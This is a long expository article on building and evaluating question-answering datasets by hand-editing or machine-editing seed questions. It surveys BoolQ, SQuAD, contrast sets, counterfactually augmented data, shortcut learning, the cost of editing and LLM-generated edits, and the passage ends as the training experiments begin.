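# Rewriting Seed Questions by Hand to Train and Test Question-Answering Models

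## Question-answering datasets, shortcuts and the idea of small edits

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing concerned with programs that answer questions asked in ordinary language. In reading comprehension, its most studied form, the program is also given a passage to answer from. Researchers build and test these programs with datasets of thousands of questions, each paired with a passage and a *gold answer*, the answer counted as correct. Such datasets are expensive because people have to write or check every question. Models that do well on them have also often turned out to be easy to mislead.

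One response to both problems is to reuse existing questions. An annotator takes a *seed question*, changes a few words so that the correct answer changes, and adds the *edited question* to the dataset. A seed and the questions edited from it form a *cluster*. In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) tested this way of building a training set with yes/no questions. One of their seeds is "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?", and the answer is no. An annotator changed it to "Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons?", for which the answer is yes. The edited questions were often harder than the originals for models, but not for people.

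### Passages, answers and scores

Yes/no questions are the simplest case. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" According to the passage, the team reached the finals once and lost to Pittsburgh in 2016, so the gold answer is no, although the passage never states this directly. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right.

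Other datasets ask for a *span*, a stretch of words copied from the passage. The best known is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, built by paying crowdworkers to write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. To "What causes precipitation to fall?" the gold answer is the single word "gravity". Scoring spans takes more care, since two sensible readers may mark slightly different stretches of text. *Exact match* gives credit only for the same words, leaving aside punctuation and articles. *F1* gives partial credit for overlap. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the gold answer) with recall (the share of the gold answer's words that the model produced). Suppose the gold answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough". With "the" dropped, the gold answer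 has four words and the model has found two of them:

precision = 2/2 = 1; recall = 2/4 = 0.5  
F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

The same answer has an exact match score of zero. When a question has several gold answers, the SQuAD score uses the best match. Papers usually report the average over all questions on a scale of 0 to 100.

Most of the models in the older studies learned in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns general patterns of language from a huge amount of plain text. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, largely by guessing hidden words. In *fine-tuning*, researchers continue the training on questions with gold answers so that the network learns to output an answer, such as a probability of "yes" or the positions where a span starts and ends. Without fine-tuning, none of the pre-trained models that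 Clark and colleagues tried could beat always answering "yes", which is right 62% of the time on their data. Fine-tuning brought the large version of BERT to 77%.

Researchers test whether a model has learned anything beyond its training questions by holding some questions back, usually through a random split. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues put 80% of the articles into the training set, 10% into a development set for tuning and 10% into the final test set. The test questions are new to the model, but they come from the same pool of workers, who followed the same instructions on the same kind of article. Any habits those workers had therefore appear in both the training and test questions.

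### How a model can score well without reading closely

A *shortcut* is a superficial cue that predicts the answer in one dataset but not in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy problem in which they trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their location. At least three rules fit the training pictures perfectly (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and a test drawn from the same source can't be used to determine which one the network is using.

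Something similar happens with text. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on only the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answer lies in the first sentence of the passage. The model scored 85.8 F1 on held-out questions of the same kind, but 12.1 on the rest. If the held-out set had contained only first-sentence questions, nobody would have noticed the problem, because 85.8 is about what BERT scores on the whole held-out set after training on a random sample of the same size.

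Ko and colleagues built this skew on purpose, but real datasets have milder versions of it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, point to DROP, a dataset meant to test arithmetic over paragraphs, where "2" is the most common answer to questions that begin "How many". A model can also learn more than one cue. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022), the training questions could all be solved by the position of the answer, by matching words or by matching the type of answer. Position was the easiest to learn, but the models learned a mixture.

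Large language models still rely on shortcuts to some extent, even though they don't need fine-tuning on a particular dataset. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They deleted every noun from the test items, which should make most of them impossible to answer. On MNLI, an older dataset with known verbal cues, systems that answer directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance. On ANLI, whose annotators were told to fool strong models, they kept only 14–29%. Memorised test items might explain the difference, so the researchers also wrote 316 new items, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. All eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items. Grok 4.7, the one model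 that reasoned before answering, kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI (38% against 43%), though that comparison used 400 items per task.

### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

A test from the same source as the training data can hide a shortcut, and the obvious remedy is to alter the test. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this to SQuAD by adding one distracting sentence to the end of each passage. Their program turned each question into a statement with a fake answer, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar. For example, John Elway is the correct answer to a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. When the dataset's passage was followed by a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had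 jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, a strong model of the time changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

Jia and Liang also retrained one model with distracting sentences in its training passages, and its score on the altered test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they changed the test by moving the distracting sentence to the start of the passage and using a different list of fake answers, the score dropped to 39.2. The model had apparently learned to skip the last sentence and to avoid answering with a few particular names. A model trained on edits that all follow one pattern can learn just that pattern, which is a large part of the reason for having people make the edits.

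Their paper also distinguishes *oversensitive* models, which change their answer when nothing relevant has changed, from *overstable* models, which keep their answer when something relevant has changed. Edits to a question can expose either weakness, depending on whether they change the gold answer. In the television series example, "Is there gonna be a season four of da vinci demons?" is a paraphrase of the seed, so the answer is still no, and a model that switches to yes is oversensitive. "Was there a season 3?" is an *answer-changing edit*, so a model that still answers no is overstable.

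Paraphrases and answer-changing edits detect different faults. A model that looks only at the passage and ignores the question gives the same answer to every version of the question. It will pass every paraphrase test if it got the seed right, but it must get one of the two questions wrong when an edit changes the answer. A model that switches between yes and no whenever any word changes will pass the answer-changing edits but fail every paraphrase. A dataset with only one kind of edit could therefore reward one of these faulty models.

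When the edit is to the passage, the type of edit is a less reliable guide to the weakness it exposes. Jia and Liang's distracting sentence doesn't change the correct answer, but it exposes overstability, because the sentence is an altered copy of the question and the model treats it as if it were unaltered. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people make errors similar to those of language models when a one-word change alters the right answer to an everyday causal problem. A wrong answer to an edited question is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that a model lacks something people have.

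### Earlier forms of the idea

Linguists have long used *minimal pairs*, two expressions that differ in one element, such as "bat" and "pat", where the difference in meaning shows that the element matters. Hector Levesque and colleagues applied the method to artificial intelligence in 2011 with the Winograd schema, a sentence containing an ambiguous pronoun and one word that decides what the pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A program that relies on which nouns usually occur with which verbs gets at most one of the two sentences right.

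The shared task "Build It Break It, The Language Edition", described in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017), turned this into a contest. "Builders" submitted systems, and "breakers", who had seen those systems' output on other sentences, edited given sentences to make minimal pairs. The edit could change the correct label or keep it. A pair "broke" a system if the system got one member right and the other wrong. Most of the activity was in sentiment analysis, where the task was to decide whether a film review was favourable. Each of the six sentiment systems broke on 24–29% of the pairs. One team changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough", which turns a complaint into mild praise, but all six systems still classified it as negative. The organisers acknowledged that some of the breakers' labels were doubtful and that some edits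 were too large for the pairs to be minimal.

SQuAD 2.0 came a year later and was much bigger. In the original SQuAD, every question had an answer in the passage, so a model could pick the span that looked most likely without checking that it answered the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions that look answerable but are not. Crowdworkers wrote them with the existing questions on screen as inspiration, and many read like edits. Where a passage says that some later laws met little opposition, the new question asks "Which laws faced significant opposition?" In a sample of 100, 21 swapped a name, number or date, 20 used an antonym, 9 added or removed a negation, and 7 turned out to be answerable. The best model scored 66.3 F1 on the new test, while the same design had reached 85.8 on the old one. Questions that a program had made unanswerable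 by swapping words were far easier. The same design scored 89.6 on a test that included them, against 67.6 on the comparable set with the human-written ones.

That difficulty did not last. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records that models passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019, ten months after the first results. Tricky questions can stop being difficult for models that have trained on thousands of similar ones.

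### Two choices that are easy to confuse

Anyone who wants harder or more informative questions must decide whether to edit existing questions or write new ones. They must also decide whether to put a *model in the loop*, which means letting annotators (or a filter) see how a model answers while the dataset is being built. Papers often present these two decisions together, and "adversarial" can refer to either, but all four combinations exist.

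| | No model in the loop | Model in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **Edited from existing items** | Contrast sets (Gardner and colleagues); counterfactually augmented data (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton) | Khashabi and colleagues; Build It Break It |
| **Newly written or collected** | SQuAD; SQuAD 2.0; BoolQ | ANLI; DROP; Quoref |

Contrast sets are small groups of test items that experts edit from one original, and counterfactually augmented data is training data extended with minimal edits that flip the label. Quoref is a reading-comprehension dataset about who or what a phrase refers to. Both Quoref and DROP were built using a model to filter out questions the model could already answer. A few placements are approximate, since SQuAD 2.0 is closer to editing and the breakers of 2017 saw how the systems had handled other sentences but not the breakers' own.

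If a dataset of edited questions made with a model in the loop beats a dataset of new questions made without one, the improvement could come from the editing, the model, or both. Jia and Liang's experiment gives some idea of how much the model alone can contribute. The 36.4 figure comes from a version in which the program tried several distracting sentences on each model and kept the most damaging one. With one sentence chosen at random, the sixteen models average about 47. But people's scores fell nearly as much between the random version and the worst-case version, from 89.2 to 79.5. Jia and Liang attribute most of that drop to ordinary mistakes, which are more likely to count when only the worst of several attempts is scored. Some of what looks like a weakness the program found in a model is therefore an effect of picking the worst case.

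### BoolQ

The central experiments on edited questions all start from BoolQ, so they share its peculiarities. To collect yes/no questions that people had asked because they wanted to know the answer, Clark and colleagues took anonymised Google searches that began with words such as "is", "did" or "can", and kept those for which a Wikipedia page was among the first five results. An annotator then looked for a passage that answered the question and marked it "yes" or "no". Adding about 3,000 questions from an earlier Google dataset brought the total to roughly 16,000, with 9,400 for training and 3,200 each for development and test. About 62% of the answers are "yes".

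BoolQ appears fairly free of shortcuts on the simplest check, which is to give a model only part of the input. A BERT model reached 64.5% accuracy with the question alone and 66.7% with the passage alone, little better than always answering "yes". The best model given both reached 80.4% in 2019. When three of the paper's authors carefully relabelled 110 examples, the dataset's answers matched theirs 90% of the time. About half of the disagreements were debatable cases and the rest were clear mistakes. A small difference between two models with accuracy near 90% may therefore mean very little.

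The people who typed the searches behind BoolQ's questions had not seen the passage and did not know the answer, whereas an annotator who edits a seed question knows both. Negation is also rare in BoolQ's questions and passages, but inserting a "no" or a "not" is one of the easiest ways to flip an answer. Edited questions therefore differ from their seeds in the kind of author and, somewhat, in the kind of question, as well as in the gold answer.

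## How annotators and language models rewrite a seed question

Khashabi and colleagues sampled about 4,000 BoolQ questions as seeds and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to edit them. Several people then answered each edited question, and the gold answer came from them rather than from the writer.

### From a seed to a cluster

Workers had to read detailed instructions and pass an accompanying test to qualify. They also had to come from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia, hold the platform's "Master" status, and have finished at least 500 tasks with an acceptance rate of 95% or more.

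A worker then saw a passage, a seed question and its gold answer, and had to change the question so that the answer flipped. The new question had to be in proper English, and the worker could add or remove at most four terms. Without a limit, a worker could ask something unrelated about the same passage, and the questions in the cluster would have little in common beyond their topic. In pilot runs, people used different strategies for "yes" and "no" questions, so the researchers ran the two kinds of seed in separate phases to give workers fewer things to keep in mind at once.

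Workers also tested their edits on RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT that the researchers had fine-tuned on BoolQ. For each seed, they kept writing edits until RoBERTa had low confidence in the correct answer. For example, if the correct answer is yes and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.97, the edit is easy and the worker should try again. If the model gives it 0.55, the edit counts as challenging even though the model is still right. The researchers never required a wrong answer, and they kept some questions that are easy for the model. They wanted to discourage dull edits, but the method presumably also favors questions that are hard for this particular RoBERTa.

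A worker who means to flip an answer may fail to, or may write a question that the passage doesn't answer. To catch this, three workers answered every edited question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred from the paragraph". The researchers dropped questions without a consistent majority, along with those that most workers marked as impossible to infer. The workers saw all the edited questions for a passage together, which saves time because they read the passage only once, but also lets one question influence the answer to the next. So people then answered each question again on its own, with only "yes" and "no" as options, and the researchers removed the questions on which these people disagreed.

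Annotators still disagreed about some answers. The notes that accompany the released data, *Natural Perturbations for BoolQ*, give the example "is thanksgiving sometimes the last thursday of the month?" According to the passage, the holiday falls on the fourth Thursday of November, which is often the last, so the answer is yes. The passage also mentions that Lincoln proclaimed a day of thanksgiving for the last Thursday of the month, which makes the question more confusing. The recorded agreement on "yes" is 0.75, and a flag marks the question as hard for RoBERTa.

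The finished set has 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters. The median cluster size is 3, so a typical cluster is a seed with two edits, but a few big clusters raise the mean to 4.3. There are 9,727 questions for training, 4,434 for development and 3,162 for testing. No cluster is split between these parts, which prevents a model from gaining an unfair advantage on a question by training on others from the same cluster.

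### What people changed and what a paraphraser changed

The paper shows one full cluster next to the output of a machine paraphraser, a program that rewords a sentence while keeping its meaning. The cluster's seed is the question about a fourth season of *Da Vinci's Demons*, and its answer is no.

| Version of the seed | Written by | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a season 3 of da vinci's demons? | Person | Yes |
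| There be a season 4 of da vinci's demons? | Person | No |
| Will there be no season 4 of da vinci's demons? | Person | Yes |
| Will there be a season four of da vinci demons? | Program | No |
| Will there be season four of da vinci demons? | Program | No |
| Is there a season four of da vinci demons? | Program | No |
| Is there gonna be a season four of da vinci demons? | Program | No |

The question about season 3 is the best of the human edits because its writer had to learn from the passage that a third season existed, and a model has to find the same fact to answer it. "Will there be no season 4" flips the answer by adding one word, but it is slightly awkward because many English speakers would reply "No, there won't" to mean what the dataset records as "yes". The paper also presents "There be a season 4" as a human edit, although it is ungrammatical and doesn't change the answer.

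The program only spelled out numbers, dropped articles or made the wording more casual. It was designed to preserve meaning and didn't take the passage as input, so it was very unlikely to change the answer. Khashabi and colleagues found that these paraphrases gave the model too little to learn from to improve its accuracy, and they left them out of the main comparison. This is evidence against using paraphrases as training data, but not against using a program to draft edits that change the answer, since this one wasn't designed to make them.

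Other human edits besides the season 4 example probably kept their seed's answer too. If 62% of the seeds had the answer "yes", as in BoolQ as a whole, each seed had the same number of edits, and every edit flipped the answer, about 44% of the full set would be "yes". The actual figure is 56%, so either many edits kept the answer or workers wrote far more edits for the "no" seeds than for the "yes" seeds.

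### Reviews and sentence pairs

At about the same time, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowdworkers edit film reviews and natural language inference examples to weaken shortcuts in the training data. If horror films get worse reviews on average, a model may learn to treat the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review. When someone makes a negative horror review positive and changes nothing else, the word appears once with each label.

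The researchers excluded the longest fifth of the reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. They asked two workers to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The task had no word limit and involved no model. Over four weeks, the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. They then kept one random revision per review.

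Some edits are blunt, such as changing "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Others are more subtle. One worker changed "is fantastic", describing the world of Atlantis, to "is supposed to be fantastic", and another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to make the praise sarcastic. It would be hard to write a rule that produces edits like these.

Two people edited each review, so the researchers could measure how often they changed the same words. They divided the number of positions that both editors changed by the number that at least one changed. If one editor changes words 3, 8 and 12 and the other changes words 8 and 20, they share one position out of four, or 25%. The average over all reviews was 25.5%, with 42% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16% for the longest ones. There are many ways to reverse the sentiment of a long review, and each edit changes only some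 of the words that make it positive or negative.

Each inference example has a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, the sentence that may or may not follow from it. Workers edited the hypothesis twice, once for each of the two labels it didn't already have, and in a separate task they did the same with the premise. One premise describes an older man with glasses who raises his eyebrows. The original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. "The man wears glasses" follows from it, and "The man wears bifocals" may or may not be true. Three new workers then judged each pair. The researchers accepted the workers' judgment when all three agreed and otherwise decided themselves. They kept a seed only if all four of its edits were valid, which removed about 9% of the data and left 9,064 edited pairs.

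### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues wanted test items rather than training data, and they advised against using crowdworkers. They reasoned that the people who designed a dataset know best which abilities it should test, and that this knowledge is hard to put into instructions for crowdworkers. The editors were usually the dataset's own authors, and all were researchers who knew it well.

An expert lists the phenomena the dataset should cover, then samples items from the test set and edits them according to the list. For DROP, the list had three entries: adding a step of reasoning to a question, inverting part of its meaning ("shortest" to "longest"), and changing the order of events. Editors could change the passage as well as the question. Researchers can then report scores for each edit type, but they may miss abilities that aren't on the list.

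BoolQ was an awkward case because its questions come from Google searches and have no intended set of abilities to list. One person wrote 339 edits in 70 clusters by changing adjectives, entities and events, and a second person checked them. "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?" became "Did Deion Sanders ever play in a world series?", which changes the answer from no to yes. In another pair, "Does the president live in the White House?" became "Did George Washington live in the White House?" According to the passage, every president since John Adams has lived there, so a reader must also know that Washington came before Adams.

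Experts make mistakes too. One of the paper's three sample edits asks whether *The Fate of the Furious* is "the first of multiple movies", and gives the answer as yes. But the passage mentions plans for a ninth and a tenth film, which suggests this one was the eighth. A single checker can easily miss such an error.

Gardner and colleagues also kept models out of the editing. They thought it was fine to try a few sample edits on a model when deciding which phenomena to cover, but editors who watch a model's output while they work will gradually come to target that model's particular faults. Khashabi and colleagues took that risk to get more interesting questions. The risk is more serious in a test set, which should be fair to future models, than in a training set.

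| | Khashabi and colleagues | Kaushik and colleagues | Gardner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Editors** | Screened crowdworkers | Screened crowdworkers | Researchers, usually the dataset's authors |
| **Limit on changes** | Up to four terms | No unnecessary changes | Expert judgement, guided by a list of phenomena |
| **Model in the loop** | Yes, as a guide | No | No |
| **Checking** | Three workers, then each question alone | The researchers (reviews) or three workers (sentence pairs) | For BoolQ, one other person |
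| **Time or price** | $0.20 per question | 4–5 minutes and $0.65 per edit; $0.15 per check | 1–3 minutes per item for most datasets |

A limit of four terms is easy to enforce, but it is a crude measure of how much a question has changed, because adding "no" can reverse a question and a natural rewording with six new words may barely alter it. The instruction "no unnecessary changes" is closer to what researchers want, but it leaves much more to the worker's judgement. Crowdworkers' rewrites need extra checking but are more varied. More than 500 people contributed to the final data of Kaushik and colleagues, whereas one person wrote all the BoolQ contrast sets, and that person's habits presumably affect the whole test.

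### Whether editing is cheaper than writing

Khashabi and colleagues paid about $0.20 per edited question. They didn't know what BoolQ had cost, so they assumed a typical new question costs $0.60, which makes the cost ratio 0.33. At those prices, four new questions cost $2.40, while one new question with three edits costs $1.20. They found edited questions to be the better purchase for training only when the ratio was about 0.6 or lower.

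The $0.60 price for a new question is a guess, and it fits BoolQ poorly because nobody was paid to write that dataset's questions. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison assumes workers write questions about a given passage. Other projects paid more for editing. Kaushik and colleagues, for example, paid $0.65 for a single revision, more than the assumed price of a new question, although a film review takes much longer to edit than a one-line question. The experts weren't especially fast. They took 16 hours to make and check 339 BoolQ edits, or almost three minutes each. Film reviews took about seven minutes each, and sentence parsing took 10 to 15 because few sentences could be altered in the right way and the editor had to redo part of the grammatical analysis.

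The most direct evidence comes from Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), who compared editing with writing under otherwise similar conditions in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*. Professional annotators saw a premise and produced three hypotheses, one for each label. In the baseline version they typed into empty boxes. In one editing version each box held a copy of the premise, and in another it held a similar sentence from Wikipedia. The researchers expected the pre-filled text to save time, but every version took 3 to 4 minutes per premise. The annotators did the editing versions after the baseline, so they had more practice by then, which if anything should have made editing look faster than it is.

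In ordinary inference data, negative words such as "no" and "never" are strongly associated with contradiction, because adding one is the easiest way for a writer to contradict something. When annotators edited a copy of the premise instead, most of this association disappeared and no strong new one replaced it. This is a clear benefit, and it may make editing worth paying for even when it doesn't save money.

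These results are less contradictory than they look, because much of the work in writing a question about a passage is reading the passage. Bowman and colleagues' annotators wrote three sentences per premise in both the baseline and the editing versions, so editing could only save them some typing. Khashabi and colleagues compared several edits of one seed with new questions at a flat price each. If most of their saving comes from using a passage more than once, a writer who asked four unrelated questions about the same passage would save nearly as much. A cost ratio of 0.33 is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and none of these studies timed the same people editing and writing yes/no questions.

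### Programs that know the new answer

Because people are expensive, an obvious alternative is to have a program write the edits. Gardner and colleagues saw a circularity in this, since a program seems to need the ability the question is supposed to test in order to change the question's answer and know the new one. The machine methods that followed mostly make edits for which the new answer is known in advance or easy to calculate.

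Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, calculate the answer to each rewritten question. One model first breaks the original question into simple steps. For "Which gallery was founded first, Hughes-Donahue Gallery or Art Euphoric?" the steps are: find when the first was founded, find when the second was founded, and return the earlier. A rule then alters one of the steps, for example by replacing "return the earlier" with "return the difference". A second model turns the altered steps back into a question, such as "How many years after Hughes-Donahue Gallery was founded was Art Euphoric founded?" The new answer often follows from the rule. If a question asks which of two things is larger and the rule changes "larger" to "smaller", the answer must be the other one. Otherwise, a question-answering model answers the simple steps one at a time and a program combines the results.

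The method produced 61,231 new examples from the DROP development set alone. Crowdworkers checked a sample and accepted 85% of the DROP examples and 89% of those from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining two paragraphs. The share of valid examples depended heavily on the rule. Turning a "how many" question into a yes/no question ("more than two?") gave a valid example at least 97% of the time. Changing the last step to a different operation, as in the gallery example, did so 84.5% of the time on HotpotQA and only 55% on DROP. The yes/no rule also produced 92% of the DROP examples, so the set is much less varied than its size suggests.

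Workers took a median of 31 seconds to check an example, which Geva and colleagues describe as roughly ten times faster than writing contrast sets by hand. That estimate seems too high, since Gardner and colleagues reported 1 to 3 minutes per example for most datasets, and their figures for DROP work out at about one minute. Three workers also checked each machine-generated example, so the total labour may have been about the same.

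Training on the generated examples mainly improved scores on other generated examples. A model called TASE improved from 54.8 to 66.5 F1 on the generated DROP test, but only from 60.4 to 61.1 on the experts' DROP contrast set, which is not a significant change. The model apparently learned to handle the kinds of edits the program makes, but little of this carried over to the kinds people write.

Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, choose a new answer and then generate a question for it. They point out that a seemingly harmless edit can make a question unanswerable, as when "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club?" becomes "Who captained the club in 2050?" To avoid this, they first run a system that searches Wikipedia for passages and answers, and they collect its plausible wrong answers. For the Richmond question, whose correct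 answer is Trent Cotchin, these include Jeff Hogg, who captained the team in 1994, and Steve Morris, who captained the reserves. A second model then writes questions for which these are the correct answers, such as "Who captained the team in 1994?" Six question-answering models try each new question, and the program discards it unless at least five give the intended answer. Of the remaining questions, the program keeps the one that differs from the seed by the fewest words.

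This gives more varied edits than a fixed set of rules. About half of them change the person or thing the question is about, 30% change what it asks about them, and only 1% are negations. In a manual check, 96 out of 100 questions were fluent. But in 30% of a sample, the passage didn't answer the question or the recorded answer was wrong, and filtering with six models only reduced this to 25%. The filtering models share some weaknesses with the models that write the questions, so their agreement is a poor substitute for a human check. *CATfOOD* (2023) later replaced the question writer with prompted large language models and reported that over 90% of the questions were fluent. But the Richmond data show that fluent questions can still have wrong answers.

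The data was still useful for training even though a quarter of it was wrong. Paranjape and colleagues doubled the size of a training set with these questions and tested the model on other datasets. Exact match rose from 35.9 to 42.9 on biomedical questions and from 50.6 to 53.4 on HotpotQA, but fell slightly on SQuAD, from 80.3 to 79.9. Adding the same number of machine-written questions about random Wikipedia passages lowered all three scores, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gains. These examples stretch the idea of an edited question, because the passage changes along with the question and the program isn't limited to four terms.

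The edits may not have to be so small. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite film reviews to have the opposite sentiment, and allowed it much larger changes than Kaushik and colleagues had allowed their workers. In some settings, models trained on these looser rewrites did better than models trained on the human edits, which suggests that the variety of a program's rewrites can compensate for their lack of precision.

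### How often a language model's edit changes the answer

Current language models can follow a plain instruction to change a text so that its label changes, without rules or retrieval. Their measured success rate depends a lot on whether it counts changes in the correct label, as judged by people, or changes in a classifier's prediction. Many papers report the rate of changed predictions as though it were the rate of changed labels.

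In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters edit news articles to change their topic, film reviews to change their sentiment, and inference examples to change their label. Ninety native English speakers then chose the right label for a sample of the edits, 45 for each combination of model, method and dataset. The correct label had changed in 62–87% of the news articles and 42–73% of the reviews. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did worse than the 8-billion one on both news and reviews, with both prompting methods.

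The rate for the inference examples was 100% in all ten combinations of model and method. That result is hard to trust because the judges agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The same study also tried other language models and classifiers as judges, but even the best differed from the human verdict by an average of 22.78 percentage points. The researchers concluded that people still need to check the edits.

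Repeated attempts can greatly increase the share of edits that change a classifier's prediction. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits a text and a BERT classifier labels the result. If the label hasn't changed, the language model gets feedback and tries again. With a single plain prompt, Llama 3.3 changed the classifier's prediction for 92% of film reviews but only 42% of news articles. When it criticised its own failed edits and revised them, the rates rose to over 99% and 90%. However, the loop stops as soon as the prediction changes, even if the new prediction is wrong. Some of the extra successes could therefore be edits that mislead BERT without changing the correct label, and those would put errors into a training set.

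Changing an answer is harder for a language model when the edit must be small. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simple tables of facts, for which the smallest sufficient change can be calculated exactly. In one task, a model used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000, then had to alter those facts so that it would predict the opposite. With no limit on the size of the change, seven models succeeded 97% of the time on average, often with much larger changes than necessary. To push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 set every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases. When the instructions asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%. The models were trying to change their own predictions rather than a correct answer,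 so the figures don't carry over directly to question answering. But changing a question's answer by editing only a few words also requires an edit that is both small and sufficient.

Editing the passage and leaving the question alone is easier, since the program can choose the new answer first. *COFFEQA* (2026) has GPT-4o mini pick a replacement of the same kind as the original answer (another person, place, organisation, date or number) and then rewrite the passage around it. It leaves out questions with any other kind of answer. For *RAG-Stress* (2026), six annotators checked whether 1,000 passages with this type of edit supported the new answer, kept the relation in the question, read fluently and avoided giving away the old answer. Of these, 88.1% passed all four checks (91.5% for one trivia dataset and 86.0% for HotpotQA). Passage edits can't replace question edits, because a model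 may do well on them by picking the most prominent name in the passage without using the question.

In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 edited inference examples and reviewed a random 10% by hand. They found the quality consistently high and decided against a further automatic check. This may well be enough checking for training data, but it is light for a test set.

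The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of those in the 2025 studies and very likely make fewer mistakes, but that won't necessarily make their edits more useful. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate DROP and CondaQA, two datasets that people had written carefully. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negation implies. One of its passages says that a fire destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions "with the exception of a guitar and an automobile". The edited passage lists the guitar among the things destroyed, which changes the answer to whether he could still play it.

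GPT-4 Turbo did badly with the instructions that human workers had received. The researchers had to split the task into stages: identify what the passage negates, write a question about that, change the sentence so that the answer changes, and then repair the rest of the passage. One of them also judged 926 edits and 421 new questions by hand, so the low price of the output is somewhat misleading. In the final versions, 72.8% of the new CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the new DROP questions were valid. Researchers in the field who compared the machine's edits with the human ones generally preferred the machine's for keeping to the guidelines. Yet the machine's versions were easier for language models, and the models ranked differently on the two versions. Gill and colleagues think the machine's edits followed the guidelines so well partly because they were simpler.

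## Controlled experiments on training with edited questions

Edited questions could improve a training set because a model learns more from each one than from a new question, or because it learns about as much from each one and they cost less, so the same money buys more of them. The experiments on BoolQ support the second possibility much better than the first. When researchers hold the number of examples fixed, models trained on edited data often do no better than models trained on unedited data, although some training methods get more out of edited data by using the way its questions are clustered.

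### What a fixed budget buys

Khashabi and colleagues gave themselves a budget *b*, counted in new questions, so that a question written from scratch costs 1 unit. An edited question costs *r* units, where *r* is the cost ratio. A cluster of *c* questions has one seed and *c* − 1 edits, so it costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*. If *C* is the number of clusters and all of them are the same size, then

b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C

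Suppose the budget is 1,500 units and each cluster has four questions. At a cost ratio of 0.33, a cluster costs 1 + 3 × 0.33 = 1.99 units, so the budget covers 1,500 / 1.99 ≈ 754 clusters, or about 3,015 questions.

| Cost ratio | Cost of a cluster of four | Clusters | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.99 | 754 | 3,015 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 1 | 4 | 375 | 1,500 |

Without editing, the same budget always buys 1,500 separate questions. Editing at a ratio of 0.33 therefore gives twice as many questions but half as many seeds. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a model learns from the second, third and fourth questions in a cluster.

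The researchers drew various training sets from their 17,323 questions, keeping about 55% of the answers "yes". They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each set and averaged the results over five random draws. They measured robustness on the 339 BoolQ edits that Gardner and colleagues had published, and out-of-domain generalisation on 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, an earlier dataset whose questions require combining information from several sentences. They also used BoolQ's own test set to check that the model hadn't become worse at ordinary questions.

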